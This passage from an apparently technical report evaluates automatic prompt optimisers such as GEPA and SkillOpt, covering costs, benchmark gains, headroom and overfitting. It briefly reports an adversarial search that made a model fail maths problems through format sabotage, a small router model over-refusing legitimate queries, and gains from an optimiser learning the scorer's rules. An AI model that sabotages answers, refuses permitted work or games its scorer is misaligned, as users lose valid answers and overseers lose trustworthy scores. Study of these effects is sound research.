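A search with a small model therefore usually costs a few dollars. The price rises when each rollout is long, as with agents that take many steps, or when scoring needs other models. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, PUPA used fewer tokens than AIME with the same task model but cost more ($4.80 against $3.81), because it involves a second model and a judge.

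The proposer's share of the cost varies too. It was $2.17 of the $6.44 for AIME but only $0.70 of the $144.70 for ARC-AGI. Using the smaller GPT-5-nano instead of GPT-5.1 as the proposer cut the AIME bill to $3.71, but the final score was 50% instead of 60%. A year's AIME has only 30 problems, so that gap could be chance, but $2.73 is a small saving for the risk of losing 10 points.

### Costs that these figures leave out

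Someone has to label the examples, which took the two experts in the tutoring project nearly six hours in total. At an assumed rate of $50 an hour, that would cost nearly $300, more than any single search in the table. Studies that use benchmarks avoid this cost because benchmarks come with answers.

A customer may also need to run the search more than once. Dumitrescu and colleagues tested each prompt in five runs and found that a single run on a small benchmark can rank methods wrongly. Of the 141 chess searches, 21 returned the seed prompt unchanged. When the provider retires the model, the customer has to test the prompt on its successor and perhaps search again, but can usually reuse the labels.

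The largest hidden cost may be the length of the winning prompt, because the customer pays for its tokens on every query. The seed prompt in the chess study had 55 characters. GEPA's prompts averaged between 768 and 3,626 characters, depending on the task model, and a method that only adds solved examples produced prompts of 4,400 to 4,700. Longer prompts were not always better, as the biggest gain came from prompts that averaged 930 characters. Agrawal and colleagues also found that GEPA's prompts were up to 9.2 times shorter than MIPROv2's, which contain several demonstrations.

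A new prompt can also change how much the model writes, and output tokens typically cost several times as much as input tokens. With the seed prompt, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite wrote 14 tokens per chess move, while GPT-5.6 Luna, which reasons first, wrote 1,529. The best prompts that Lesort and colleagues found raised running costs for every model except Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor, whose costs fell. They suggest the new prompt made that model's very long reasoning more efficient. *MO-CAPO* (2026) optimises for cost as well as performance, so its search can select a slightly less accurate prompt that is much cheaper to run.

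Caching reduces the cost of a long prompt because the provider can reuse its processing of the fixed part and charge less. For GPT-4.1 Mini, Dumitrescu and colleagues list October 2026 prices of $0.40 per million ordinary input tokens and $0.10 per million cached ones.

### When a search pays for itself

Let F be the one-off cost of the labels and searches, g the gain in accuracy, v the value of avoiding one error, and d the extra running cost per message. The search pays for itself after N messages:

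N = F / (g × v − d)

*COBRA-Skills* (2026) lists GPT-5.4-Nano at $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.00 per million output tokens, and GPT-5.5 at $5 and $30. Suppose the firm's messages average 150 tokens and the replies 50, and the search replaces a 50-token seed prompt with a 500-token one. GPT-5.5 reads 3,000 tokens and writes 1,000 to produce each candidate. The firm labels 200 messages, half for validation and half for testing, and each label takes one minute of staff time at $30 an hour. Each error also takes one minute of staff time, which costs $0.50. The new prompt raises accuracy by 4 points.

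| | GPT-5.4-Nano as task model | GPT-5.5 as task model |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 rollouts | $0.36 | $9.50 |
| 20 proposer calls | $0.90 | $0.90 |
| Three such searches | $3.78 | $31.20 |
| 200 labels | $100 | $100 |
| Extra running cost per message | $0.00009 | $0.00225 |
| Messages needed to break even | About 5,200 | About 7,400 |

The labels make up most of both totals. With the cheap model, the proposer also costs more than the rollouts, and staged testing would save only 22 cents per search. The firm would do better to test every candidate in full and put its effort into labelling more messages. Staged testing becomes worthwhile when rollouts are expensive. If GPT-5.5 reasoned for 1,000 tokens before each reply, for example, 2,000 rollouts would cost another $60.

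The break-even point depends heavily on the gain. If only 1 point of the measured gain is real and the rest was luck in choosing the winner, the break-even point rises to about 21,000 messages with GPT-5.4-Nano and 48,000 with GPT-5.5. With GPT-5.5, any gain below 0.45 points loses money on every message, because the longer prompt costs more than the errors it prevents. Including a day of an engineer's time, at $500, would raise GPT-5.4-Nano's break-even point at the original gain from 5,200 messages to about 30,000.

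A search can pay off sooner if it lets a customer avoid a more expensive model. In the chess study, the best optimiser raised the share of puzzles Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite solved from 26.3% to 33.9%, slightly above GPT-5.6 Luna's 31.7%. With the seed prompt, 1,000 calls cost $0.17 with Flash Lite and $1.92 with Luna. Even if the longer prompt doubled Flash Lite's cost, a search at the study's average price of about $6 would pay for itself in roughly 4,000 calls. A customer who had to try all six optimisers to find the right one would need about six times as many calls.

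## How large the measured gains are

Published results on test examples that the search never used range from a gain of 31 points to a loss of more than 8 points. Much of the difference comes from what the researchers started with.

### GEPA's results

Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA on six benchmarks with two task models, the small open model Qwen3 8B and OpenAI's closed GPT-4.1 Mini.

| Benchmark | Training / validation / test examples | Qwen3 8B, seed to GEPA (%) | Gain | GPT-4.1 Mini, seed to GEPA (%) | Gain |
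|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 150 / 300 / 300 | 42.33 to 62.33 | 20.0 | 38.00 to 69.00 | 31.0 |
| HoVer | 150 / 300 / 300 | 35.33 to 52.33 | 17.0 | 46.33 to 51.67 | 5.3 |
| PUPA | 111 / 111 / 221 | 80.82 to 91.85 | 11.0 | 78.57 to 94.47 | 15.9 |
| AIME-2025 | 45 / 45 / 30 | 27.33 to 32.00 | 4.7 | 49.33 to 59.33 | 10.0 |
| LiveBench-Math | About 123 each | 48.70 to 51.95 | 3.3 | 58.20 to 64.13 | 5.9 |
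| IFBench | 150 / 300 / 294 | 36.90 to 38.61 | 1.7 | 47.79 to 52.72 | 4.9 |
| Average | | 45.23 to 54.85 | 9.6 | 53.03 to 65.22 | 12.2 |

The gains behind these averages vary widely by task. HotpotQA accounts for 42% of GPT-4.1 Mini's total gain, and HotpotQA and HoVer together account for 64% of Qwen's. Qwen's 1.7-point gain on IFBench could easily be due to chance. Each model attempted the 30 AIME problems five times, so GPT-4.1 Mini's 10-point gain means it solved three more problems on average in each run.

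The seed prompts were also very weak. In HotpotQA, the system searches for documents twice, and the one-sentence seed for the second search didn't mention looking for what the first had missed. The PUPA seed told the model to write a request that protects the user's privacy, but didn't explain how. In one optimisation run, this seed scored 82.3 on the validation set. An early revision, which told the model to replace names, dates, places and web links with general terms, scored 91.0, and later ones scored 94.4 and 94.7. A careful person could probably have written that early revision in a few minutes.

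GEPA and the other optimisers all started from the same prompts, so a weak seed doesn't explain why GEPA did better. With GPT-4.1 Mini, TextGrad gained an average of 6.1 points and MIPROv2 gained 5.6. Some searches made results worse on individual tasks. For example, MIPROv2 lowered Qwen's accuracy on AIME from 27.3% to 20.0%. But GEPA's developers ran these comparisons, so tests by other groups matter.

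### Smaller gains in other groups' tests

In the chess study, Lesort and colleagues gave the six optimisers 559 puzzles to search with and tested the resulting prompts on another 559. A puzzle counted as solved only if the model got every move right. The seed prompt was "Solve the chess puzzle by finding the single best move". Gemini 3.5 Flash was the proposer for the optimisers that needed one. The researchers ran each search three times and averaged the results.

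| Task model | Seed (%) | Best optimiser's prompts (%) | Gain (points) | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 5.84 | 5.90 | 0.1 | No |
| Jev 1.13 | 7.27 | 9.30 | 2.0 | Yes |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 8.47 | 10.44 | 2.0 | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.63 | 12.28 | 0.7 | No |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.49 | 16.28 | 1.8 | Yes |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 26.30 | 33.87 | 7.6 | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.72 | 31.72 (seed kept) | 0.0 | No |
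| Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor | 31.90 | 32.74 | 0.8 | No |

Even these gains are slightly overstated, because each row shows the optimiser that did best on the test puzzles, and a customer would have to choose one without knowing those results. Of the 47 pairings of model and optimiser, 14 brought a significant gain (without correcting for the number of comparisons) and 16 lowered the average. In the worst case, an optimiser that only adds solved examples cut GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy from 31.7% to 23.2%.

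*A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* reports no average gain. GPT-4o-mini both proposed the prompts and answered the questions on six datasets covering maths, logic, factual claims and everyday reasoning, with 200 test questions each. The starting prompts averaged 74.5%, and the optimised prompts averaged 74.0% to 74.3%, whether the search had 100, 200 or 300 examples.

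That search was limited, though, to three rounds and a narrow range of edits. The starting prompts demanded an answer without any explanation, and the meta-prompt told the proposer to preserve the output format. These instructions probably ruled out asking the model to work through a problem before answering, which is often the most useful edit for a model that doesn't reason by default.

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Black-Box Prompt Optimization*, asked whether gains shrink as models grow. They tested EvoPrompt, ProTeGi and BPO, which uses a small trained model to rewrite prompts. The two classification tasks each had 500 training and 500 test examples. With DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion weights, the three methods gained an average of 0.5 points (two or three test examples) on the sentiment of film reviews, from a baseline of 56%, and 0.7 points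 on news topics, from about 84%. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the average gains were 0.5 and 1.1 points.

EvoPrompt had more effect on smaller models. On the film reviews, it raised accuracy, relative to its starting value, by 12% with a Qwen 2.5 model of 7 billion weights, by 5.9% with the 72-billion version and by 1.1% with DeepSeek V3. Zhou, Wu and colleagues think model size is the main reason. But the tasks also left little to improve. The seed prompt for news topics already listed the four categories. On film reviews, every optimised prompt for the two large models scored between 56.2% and 58.2%, perhaps because people disagree about whether a review is positive or very positive.

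### Headroom

Giummarra and colleagues write headroom as a formula:

H = s_max − s_base

Here s_base is the seed's score, and s_max is the best score that any prompt could reach with the same weights, model settings and scoring rule. A search's true gain can't exceed H. Suppose 12 of the 20 messages that the firm's seed gets wrong depend on facts missing from the message, such as the customer's contract. H is then about 8 points, and the candidate that gained 4 points has achieved about half of the possible gain.

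As with the seven optimisers on GSM-Hard, the best prompt found so far only sets a lower bound on s_max. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), GEPA had up to 5,000 rollouts to find good opening words for two base models' answers to maths problems. Short openings from a different search beat GEPA's on all three benchmarks, even though that search used no answer labels. GEPA's results were therefore below s_max, though it was run only once per model.

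Prompt optimisation has little room to raise scores when the model can't do the task or already does it well. GPT-4o Mini solves about 6% of the chess puzzles and probably can't play well enough for advice to help. In *Compile as Hypothesis* (Yang and Li, 2026), a reasoning model solved all 60 problems from two years of AIME, so its score could not improve. The large gains come when the model can do the task but the seed prompt leaves out something it needs.

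The prompt may be missing a rule about the task. *Influence of Prompt Engineering on Small Language Models for Guarded Query Routing* (2026) tested small models on sending each query to the right specialist or rejecting it as off topic. With the standard prompt, Granite 4 Tiny rejected too many legitimate queries, and optimisation raised its score by 28.8 points. Qwen3.5 2B already balanced accepting and rejecting queries well, and gained nothing. A fault in the output format can have an even larger effect. Qwen3-4B scored about 60 points lower on GSM8K when asked for the answer before the working.

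Yang and Li argue that prompts can fix misunderstandings about format or instructions, but can't make up for missing knowledge or an output limit that is too small. On 30 very hard exam questions, the model got two or three right under every prompt they tried. On 190 graduate-level science questions, five methods scored between 85.3% and 86.8%, and a reflective search rejected every candidate in 28 rounds.

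Yang and Li's evidence from business tasks is weaker because they had only 20 test examples per task. On the financial analysis task, they report that GEPA gained almost nothing with qwen3.8-flash but 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1 with gpt-6. (The two scores they list for gpt-6, 0.704 and 0.891, differ by 0.187.) They attribute about a quarter of the gain to GEPA working out the scorer's own rules from the scorer's feedback.

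Headroom also explains the shrinking gains better than model size does. Larger and newer models need less instruction, and many now reason before answering without being asked. Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) tested six models on seven benchmarks in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*. The best prompting method raised the average score of Qwen3 4B by 12.6 points, but raised that of o3 Mini, the only reasoning model tested, by 2.3 points.

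There are exceptions. *PromptFlow* (2025) reports larger improvements in text classification and picking out names for the reasoning model QwQ-32b than for Qwen-Max, which doesn't reason first. In the chess study, the third strongest of the eight models gained the most.

The room for improvement also depends on the whole set-up, so a gain on one version of a benchmark may not appear on another. GEPA gained 31 points on HotpotQA with a system that had to find its own documents. When Giummarra and colleagues gave two stronger models ten paragraphs, including the two needed to answer the question, GEPA did not improve on the one-line seed prompt.

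### Better answers, readable answers and completed calls

A higher score doesn't always mean the model has become better at the task. The score can also rise because the scorer can read more of the answers or because more calls finish without an error, and Giummarra and colleagues distinguish these gains from better content.

On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, GEPA raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's accuracy from 85.2% to 90.8% on 250 test questions. The new prompt fixed 18 answers and broke 4. In 12 of the 18 cases, the model had reached its limit of 4,096 output tokens under the seed prompt without giving an answer that the scorer could find. In the other 6, its answer had been mathematically right but in the wrong form, such as 106 instead of 106°. The researchers checked individual answers and found no case in which the new prompt had corrected a demonstrable mathematical error.

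The 12 completed answers are still valuable, since a customer can't use an empty reply. They also show that Yang and Li's rule about output limits is too strong. No prompt helped in Yang and Li's test with a 150-token limit, but the DeepSeek model had enough room to answer once GEPA's prompt told it to give only the final result. By contrast, *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* (2026) found that optimisers moved prompts from a strict format towards open reasoning, which caused problems when the output limit was tight.

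Format alone can account for a large difference in score. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to find an instruction that would make GPT-5 Mini fail at AIME without contradicting the task. The resulting prompt put trivia about honey and the Nile around the directions for presenting the answer. Accuracy fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model ended its replies with the placeholder "final answer" instead of a number.

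Giummarra and colleagues score failed calls as zero, so a prompt can score higher just because more calls finish. In an early run with Qwen3.8-27B on MATH-500, 40 of 250 calls failed with the seed prompt and 26 with GEPA's prompt, while accuracy rose from 80.4% to 85.2%. The drop of 14 failures could explain the whole gain, and the prompt may not have caused that drop, because the tests ran one after another on an unreliable server. When the researchers repeated the experiment, only one call failed under each prompt, yet accuracy rose from 82.8% to 90.4%. That gain must have come from the answers themselves, though some of it could still be due to their format.

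The chess study shows more clearly that a new prompt can improve the content of answers. Jev 1.13 chooses from the list of legal moves instead of writing text, so it can't give an illegal or unreadable answer. GEPA raised its accuracy from 7.3% to 9.3%, so the new prompt led it to better moves. This gain is much smaller than those from repairing a broken format, but a customer couldn't get it by writing a more forgiving scorer.

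### Instructions or worked examples

A customer with labelled examples can also put some of them directly into the prompt. *Teach Better or Show Smarter?* (Wan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) compared this with searching for instructions, using PaLM 2 models on BIG-Bench Hard and a similar budget for each method. In most cases, well-chosen examples with an unoptimised instruction beat an optimised instruction with unoptimised examples. Some of the optimised instructions helped mainly because they contained something close to worked examples.

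Agrawal and colleagues think this has changed because newer models follow instructions better. GEPA writes only instructions, and it beat MIPROv2, which also adds examples, on all six benchmarks with both models. They also repeated Wan and colleagues' measurement of how much scores drop between validation and test. Wan and colleagues had found that scores fell less with examples than with instructions, whereas Agrawal and colleagues found that they fell less with GEPA's instructions than with MIPROv2's prompts.

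The two optimisers also differ in many other ways, so GEPA's lead doesn't isolate the effect of the examples. Comparing MIPROv2 with and without examples is fairer. With GPT-4.1 Mini, adding them raised its average score only from 57.1% to 58.7%. Its score rose from 38% to 58% on HotpotQA, but fell from 91.9% to 83.4% on PUPA and by about 3 points each on IFBench and HoVer.

The chess results are equally mixed. Two optimisers that only add examples raised Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite's accuracy by 6.1 and 6.9 points, while two that only change the instruction raised it by 0.7 and 2.8. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, GEPA's instructions did better than examples. The simpler example-based optimiser lowered accuracy for GPT-5.6 Luna and Muse Spark, the models that wrote long reasoning before each move. Lesort and colleagues did not test why.

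Examples can also be chosen separately for each input. In the *Cross-Domain Evaluation*, a program added to each prompt the five most similar of 300 solved examples. This averaged 78.3%, about 4 points more than the optimised instructions, and raised accuracy on elementary maths from 54.5% to 66.0%. A fixed set of 200 examples averaged 77.8%. The paper tests only the best method on each dataset against the runner-up and finds no significant differences, so it is unclear whether the 4-point average lead is reliable. Still, looking up similar examples needs no search over prompts, and the firm could try it in an afternoon with the messages it has already labelled.

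### Compared with a competent hand-written prompt

Most businesses that might use an optimiser already have a prompt that someone wrote with care. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed 53 deployed agents and found that people had written 79% of the prompts by hand, often with a language model's help. Only 9% came from an optimiser. These businesses need to know how much an optimiser would improve their current prompt, but GEPA's main result tables don't include a carefully written prompt.

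The well-known request to reason step by step can produce most of the available gain. In Aali and colleagues' tests, it raised the average score over all models and benchmarks from 61.4% to 66.2%, and two optimisers that built on it averaged 66.3%. The optimisers added more on one instruction-following test, where Qwen3 4B scored 65.4% with the plain prompt, 75.3% with the request for reasoning, 78.4% with GEPA and 78.8% with MIPROv2.

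Giummarra and colleagues also tested a prompt that a person wrote using standard advice. On MATH-500, it raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 85.2% to 87.2% and Qwen's from 82.8% to 86.8%. GEPA's prompts scored 3.6 points higher than the hand-written one with both models. On HotpotQA, the hand-written prompt scored about 2 points lower than the one-line seed.

A search that starts from a good prompt has less room to improve it. In a HotpotQA pilot with a hand-tuned seed, GEPA used 1,290 rollouts and returned the seed, while SkillOpt rejected all 20 of its proposed edits. *Reinforced Agent* (2026) started GEPA from a hand-written prompt for a model that reviews another model's use of tools. Two accuracy scores rose, from 91.0% to 92.5% and from 87.6% to 90.4%, but the prompt grew from 358 to 1,599 tokens.

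The firm should therefore write a decent prompt before it runs the search. The prompt should define "urgent", state the exact output format and, if the model doesn't reason by default, ask it to think before answering. If the search then adds 2 points instead of 10, the firm has a more accurate estimate of how much the optimiser adds and can decide whether that gain justifies a longer prompt on every message.

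## Chance and overfitting in the choice of a prompt

A search can show a gain even when none of its candidates is better than the seed. Every score comes from a limited set of examples, so some candidates score above their true level and others below it, and the program picks from the highest scorers. The firm's candidate got 84 of 100 messages right and the seed got 80. Whether that 4-point gain will hold on new messages depends mostly on how many candidates the search tried and how many messages it tested them on.

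### The best of twenty equal prompts

For each message, subtract the seed's score from the candidate's. The difference is +1 for the 10 messages that the candidate fixed, −1 for the 6 it broke and 0 for the other 84. The average difference is 0.04, and the standard deviation is

σ = √(16/100 − 0.04²) ≈ 0.40

The average of n such differences has a standard error of σ/√n, which for the firm is 4 points, the same size as the measured gain. Even if the firm had tried only this one candidate, a prompt no better than the seed would do better on at least 10 of the 16 disputed messages 23% of the time.

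But the search tried 20 candidates and kept the best. Suppose all 20 are exactly as good as the seed. Each one's measured gain is then roughly a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ/√n, and the search reports the largest of k draws. To see how large that is, let Z₁ to Z_k be standard normal draws and m the expected value of the largest. For any positive t,

e^(tm) ≤ E[e^(t · max Z)] ≤ E[e^(tZ₁)] + … + E[e^(tZ_k)] = k · e^(t²/2)

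The first step holds because the exponential curve bends upwards, and the second because a sum of positive terms is at least as large as its largest term. Taking logarithms gives m ≤ (ln k)/t + t/2. The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2 ln k), where it also equals √(2 ln k). Multiplying by the standard error gives the selection noise:

expected gain from luck ≈ (σ/√n) · √(2 ln k)

Giummarra and colleagues use this formula as a rough guide. It gives 10 points for the firm, which is high because the derivation only sets an upper limit. The exact figure for 20 independent draws is 1.87 standard errors, or about 7 points. But the draws aren't quite independent, since every candidate is compared with the same seed score, and a seed that scored low by chance on these 100 messages makes all of them look good. If the seed and the candidates are all interchangeable, the expected gain from luck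 falls to about 5 points, which is still more than the 4 points the firm measured.

| Equally good candidates | Expected gain from luck, 100 messages (points) | Expected gain from luck, 1,000 messages (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.6 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 7.4 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 3.2 |

These figures treat the draws as independent. If the firm had 1,000 messages and the candidate fixed 100 and broke 60, the gain would again be 4 points, but the best of 20 prompts no better than the original would gain that much only about 1.5% of the time. Labelling more messages reduces the gain expected from chance much more than trying fewer candidates does. Ten times as many messages cuts it by two thirds, while trying 20 candidates instead of 100 cuts it by a quarter. The gain expected from chance is larger still for the worst-served group of customers, because that group has fewer messages.

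The top scorer is still the best bet among the candidates, but the firm should expect less from it than its score suggests. Suppose the true quality of the proposer's candidates varies around the seed's with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best estimate of a candidate's true gain is then its measured gain multiplied by

2² / (2² + 4²) = 0.2

So the firm should expect a true gain of about 0.8 points from the winning prompt, not the 4 points it measured. With 1,000 messages, the standard error falls to 1.26 points and the estimate of the true gain rises to 2.9. With GPT-5.5 as the task model, a true gain of 0.8 points would raise the break-even point from 7,400 messages to about 75,000.

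### Validation gains against chance levels

Giummarra and colleagues checked how well such chance levels predict results on a test set. They ran GEPA and SkillOpt on HotpotQA and MATH-500. The task models were DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, and the proposer was Claude Opus 4.8. The searches used 50 or 100 examples to choose between prompts, and the test sets had 500 questions for HotpotQA and 250 for MATH-500.

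For the DeepSeek searches, they also simulated how large a gain the search would report by chance if no candidate were better than the seed. They took the per-example differences between the winner and the seed, shifted them to average zero, resampled them with random signs, and kept the best of k such simulated candidates. They repeated this 20,000 times.

| DeepSeek search | Examples | Candidates | Gain from luck, median (95th percentile) | Validation gain | Test gain |
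|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, MATH-500 | 100 | 3 | 1.9 (4.9) | +6.0 | +4.4 |
| GEPA, HotpotQA | 100 | 9 | 2.6 (4.6) | +1.3 | −0.8 |
| SkillOpt, MATH-500 | 50 | 20 | 6.2 (9.8) | +6.0 | +0.4 |
| SkillOpt, HotpotQA | 100 | 20 | 5.9 (9.1) | +0.8 | −6.2 |

(The GEPA rows use a composite of correctness, format and completed calls. The SkillOpt rows use accuracy for MATH-500 and F1 for HotpotQA.)

The only validation gain above its 95th percentile is also the only one that clearly held up on the test set. GEPA and SkillOpt both gained 6 points, but chance could more easily produce that gain in SkillOpt's search. GEPA compared 3 prompts on 100 problems, whereas SkillOpt made 20 comparisons on 50 problems, where 6 points is three problems. SkillOpt's final document also contained fragments of its training problems that would rarely help with a new one, such as a fact about distances in a regular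 octahedron and a special case for the right triangle with sides 8, 15 and 17.

SkillOpt's HotpotQA result shows that luck can let a harmful edit through, as well as exaggerate the benefit of a useful one. The edit instructed the model to keep qualifiers in its answers, so it wrote "8,211 at the 2010 census" where the reference answer was "8,211". This helped on a handful of selection questions but hurt on many more test questions. The score dropped by 7 points between selection and test, about as much as chance would produce when selecting among 20 edits.

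Giummarra and colleagues did not calculate chance levels for the Qwen searches. GEPA kept the seed prompt on HotpotQA, and on MATH-500 it gained 5 points on the composite validation score and 7.6 points in test accuracy. SkillOpt's gain on MATH-500 shrank from 6.0 points in validation to 3.6 on the test set, and the HotpotQA edit described earlier went from a gain of 15.6 points to a loss of 3.2. After the researchers corrected for eight comparisons across the two models, only GEPA's two gains on MATH-500 and SkillOpt's two losses on HotpotQA remained significant.

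Luck in selection doesn't easily explain Qwen's reversal of nearly 19 points, which is more than twice the 95th percentile for the same search with DeepSeek. The starting scores suggest another cause, because the search began at 62.0 on the selection questions while the baseline scored 82.2 on the test. SkillOpt starts with a one-line skill document attached to the prompt and the test baseline has none, so the accepted edit may have partly repaired a problem that the baseline never had. A firm should measure the seed in the same set-up during the search and afterwards.

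The outcome also depends on what the proposer happens to write. In an earlier complete run with Qwen, SkillOpt produced a different document for HotpotQA, which lost 0.3 points on the test set instead of 3.2. The DeepSeek table covers too few searches to establish a rule for accepting prompts, and Giummarra and colleagues advise using the formula only as a warning sign. But the simulation needs no further rollouts, so it takes little compute to check any search that has saved its per-example scores.

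### How much of a gain usually survives

*Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* reports that, across 17 searches that returned an edited prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on the validation examples and 5.2 points on the test examples, about two thirds as much. Validation accuracy rose in 12 of the 17 searches, but three of those 12 prompts got one fewer test example right than the seed prompt did.

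Individual searches gave results far from that average. On a task of deciding whether a statement is hearsay under US law, GPT-4.1 Mini's accuracy rose from 76% to 96% on 25 validation statements. On 49 test statements, the same prompt corrected seven wrong answers but made six right ones wrong. On IFBench, the gain was larger on the test set, at 23.8 points compared with 14.3 on a validation set of only 14 examples. The firm therefore can't reliably predict its test gain by taking two thirds of its validation gain.

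Each of these searches produced at most three candidates, so chance could play only a small part in the choice between them. But from the second round on, the proposer's input also included the validation examples that its last edit had fixed or broken. It could then tailor the next prompt to those examples, which probably accounts for some of the shrinkage.

OPRO's gaps between training and test accuracy, often 5 to 20 points, come from much larger searches on much smaller sets. On a typical BIG-Bench Hard task, the search had about 50 questions and could test up to 1,600 candidates. A prompt that is right 70% of the time has a standard error of 6.5 points on 50 questions, and for 1,600 candidates the formula puts the gain from luck at up to 25 points. Gaps of this size are therefore possible even if no prompt contains anything specific to the training questions.

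Yang and colleagues argue that such overfitting does limited harm if all candidate prompts overfit to a similar extent, because their ranking then stays useful. To check this, they set aside a validation set as large as the training set, and accuracy on the two sets rose and fell together during the search. A high training score was still a reasonable guide to which prompt to pick, although it predicted test accuracy poorly.

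### What theory can guarantee

A generalisation bound limits how far a prompt's accuracy on new inputs can fall below its score on the examples, with a stated probability such as 95%. For a single prompt fixed in advance, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality puts the chance of a shortfall greater than ε at no more than e^(−2nε²). With N prompts, the chance that at least one of them falls short by that much is at most N times larger, which is known as the union bound. Setting this chance equal to δ and solving for ε gives

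ε = √((ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

If the firm writes its 20 candidates before looking at any validation score, ε is 17 points with 100 messages and δ at 5%. This is larger than the 7 points of expected luck because a guarantee has to cover unusually bad luck too.

The search could have produced other prompts, though, and N must count all of them if the guarantee is to cover them. A vocabulary of V tokens allows V^L prompts of length L, so ln N is L · ln V. With 50,000 tokens and a length of 50, ln N is 541, and for 100 messages ε is 1.65, or 165 points. Accuracy can't fall by more than 100 points, so the bound gives no information (statisticians call it vacuous). Reducing the bound to 10 points would take about 27,000 labelled messages.

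Most of those prompts are gibberish that no proposer would write. Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, therefore weight each prompt by P, the probability that a language model gives to its text:

ε = √((ln(1/P) + ln(n/δ) + 2) / (2n − 1))

Fluent prompts have a higher P and so a tighter bound. If the tokens in the firm's 50-token prompt each have a probability of about one in ten, ln(1/P) is 115 and ε falls from 165 points to 79, which is still too loose to help the firm.

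The method works well when there is plenty of data. Akinwande and colleagues studied a model that classifies images by matching them to a short text for each class. They built those texts with a search that added one token at a time. With the full training set of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the test error was 2.8% and the upper bound on it was 6.3%. With 20 photographs per class, the test error was 13.8% and the bound was 63.4%.

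Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, tightened the bound for small datasets by first giving the language model a description of the task. The model then assigns a higher probability to natural wording for that task, which lowers the penalty for using it. They searched for prompts to detect hate speech in online comments, using roughly 150 to 300 examples and choosing prompts by the bound instead of by accuracy alone. The selected prompt was "Is this hate speech?", with a guaranteed error of at most 46.8% and an actual test error of 11.2%. The bound is no longer vacuous, but it is too loose to distinguish between two prompts whose error rates differ by a few percentage points.

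Longer prompts need more examples. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, proved in September 2026 that a prompt's performance on a sample carries over to new inputs if the sample has many more examples than the prompt has tokens. They also proved that no guarantee covering every model can avoid such a requirement. If the length L satisfies

L ≥ N · (2 − ln η) / ln V

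where N is now the number of examples, there is a model and a task for which some prompt of that length shows a gap of at least 1 − η between the sample and new inputs. With 100 examples, a vocabulary of 50,000 and η at 0.1, a prompt of 40 tokens is long enough for a gap of 90 points. Yu and colleagues construct a model specially for this proof, so the result doesn't predict that a commercial model would behave this way. It does mean that nobody can guarantee a page-long GEPA prompt from a few hundred examples without assuming something about the model or the task.

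### Reusing the validation set

The 17-point guarantee assumed that the firm wrote all 20 candidates before looking at the validation scores. APE's first batch meets this condition, but most later methods don't. OPRO's proposer reads the scores of earlier prompts, and GEPA uses validation results to pick parents. A different set of 100 messages would have produced different scores and therefore different candidates, and N has to count those candidates too.

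The more information the proposer receives from the validation set, the weaker the guarantee becomes. If it receives only a yes or no on whether each candidate beat the best so far, twenty rounds can lead to about a million different candidates, and ε rises from 17 points to 29. If it receives each exact score out of 100, the number of possible candidates is so large that ε reaches 67 points. If it receives the validation messages themselves, as in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, counting candidates this way no longer gives a bound, and only the bounds over all possible prompts remain.

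These are worst cases, and a proposer set up to write good instructions won't exploit the validation set as fully as is mathematically possible. Still, the firm can protect its validation set without any drawback by drawing diagnoses only from training messages and giving the proposer only the information it needs about validation results.

A lucky score can also stay in the search for a long time. *SPLICE* (Acharya, Studans and colleagues, 2026) describes an optimiser that scores each candidate once and keeps that score for as long as the candidate stays in the pool. The best score in the pool can therefore never fall, even if it was a fluke, and Acharya and colleagues note that this inflates the winner's validation score.

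Scoring the pool again on fresh examples at every step would expose flukes, but it takes a lot of data. If the search keeps W prompts and rewrites each in k ways, their limit on the chance that the best score drops by more than ε in a step is

W · (1 + k) · e^(−nε²/c)

where n is the number of fresh examples and c is at most 2. With four prompts, five rewrites of each and c at 2, keeping the chance of a 5-point drop below 5% takes about 4,900 fresh examples per step. Few firms have that many, so it usually makes more sense to accept inflated scores during the search and measure the winner separately at the end.

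### Whether a short prompt can memorise its examples

Defenders of prompt search reply that overfitting should be mild, because a short, fluent prompt cannot store the answers to 100 examples the way a model with billions of weights can. Akinwande and colleagues tested this by replacing some of the training labels with random ones. A large neural network can memorise random labels, but here training accuracy fell along with test accuracy as the share of random labels grew, so the search could not fit the noise. The optimised prompts also copy little text directly. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, 16 of 19 final prompts shared no run of eight words with any benchmark example, and the other three shared only a stock mathematical phrase or an answer template.

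The defence is weaker for small sets. When Akinwande and colleagues used 20 photographs per class, their search reached a training error of 2.0% but a test error of 13.8%. With 100 classes instead of ten, the errors were 15.6% and 36.7%. The search tries thousands of tokens at every step and often ends with odd wording, so a language model that proposes ordinary sentences might overfit less.

Madras and colleagues provide some support for the idea that short, natural prompts generalise better. When they chose prompts by accuracy alone, the search found a 30-word question that listed protected characteristics and asked about intent to cause harm. Its error was 8.7% in training and 14.1% on the test set. The prompt "Is this hate speech?" had a higher training error (13.1%) but a lower test error (11.2%). However, the confidence intervals of the two test errors overlap.

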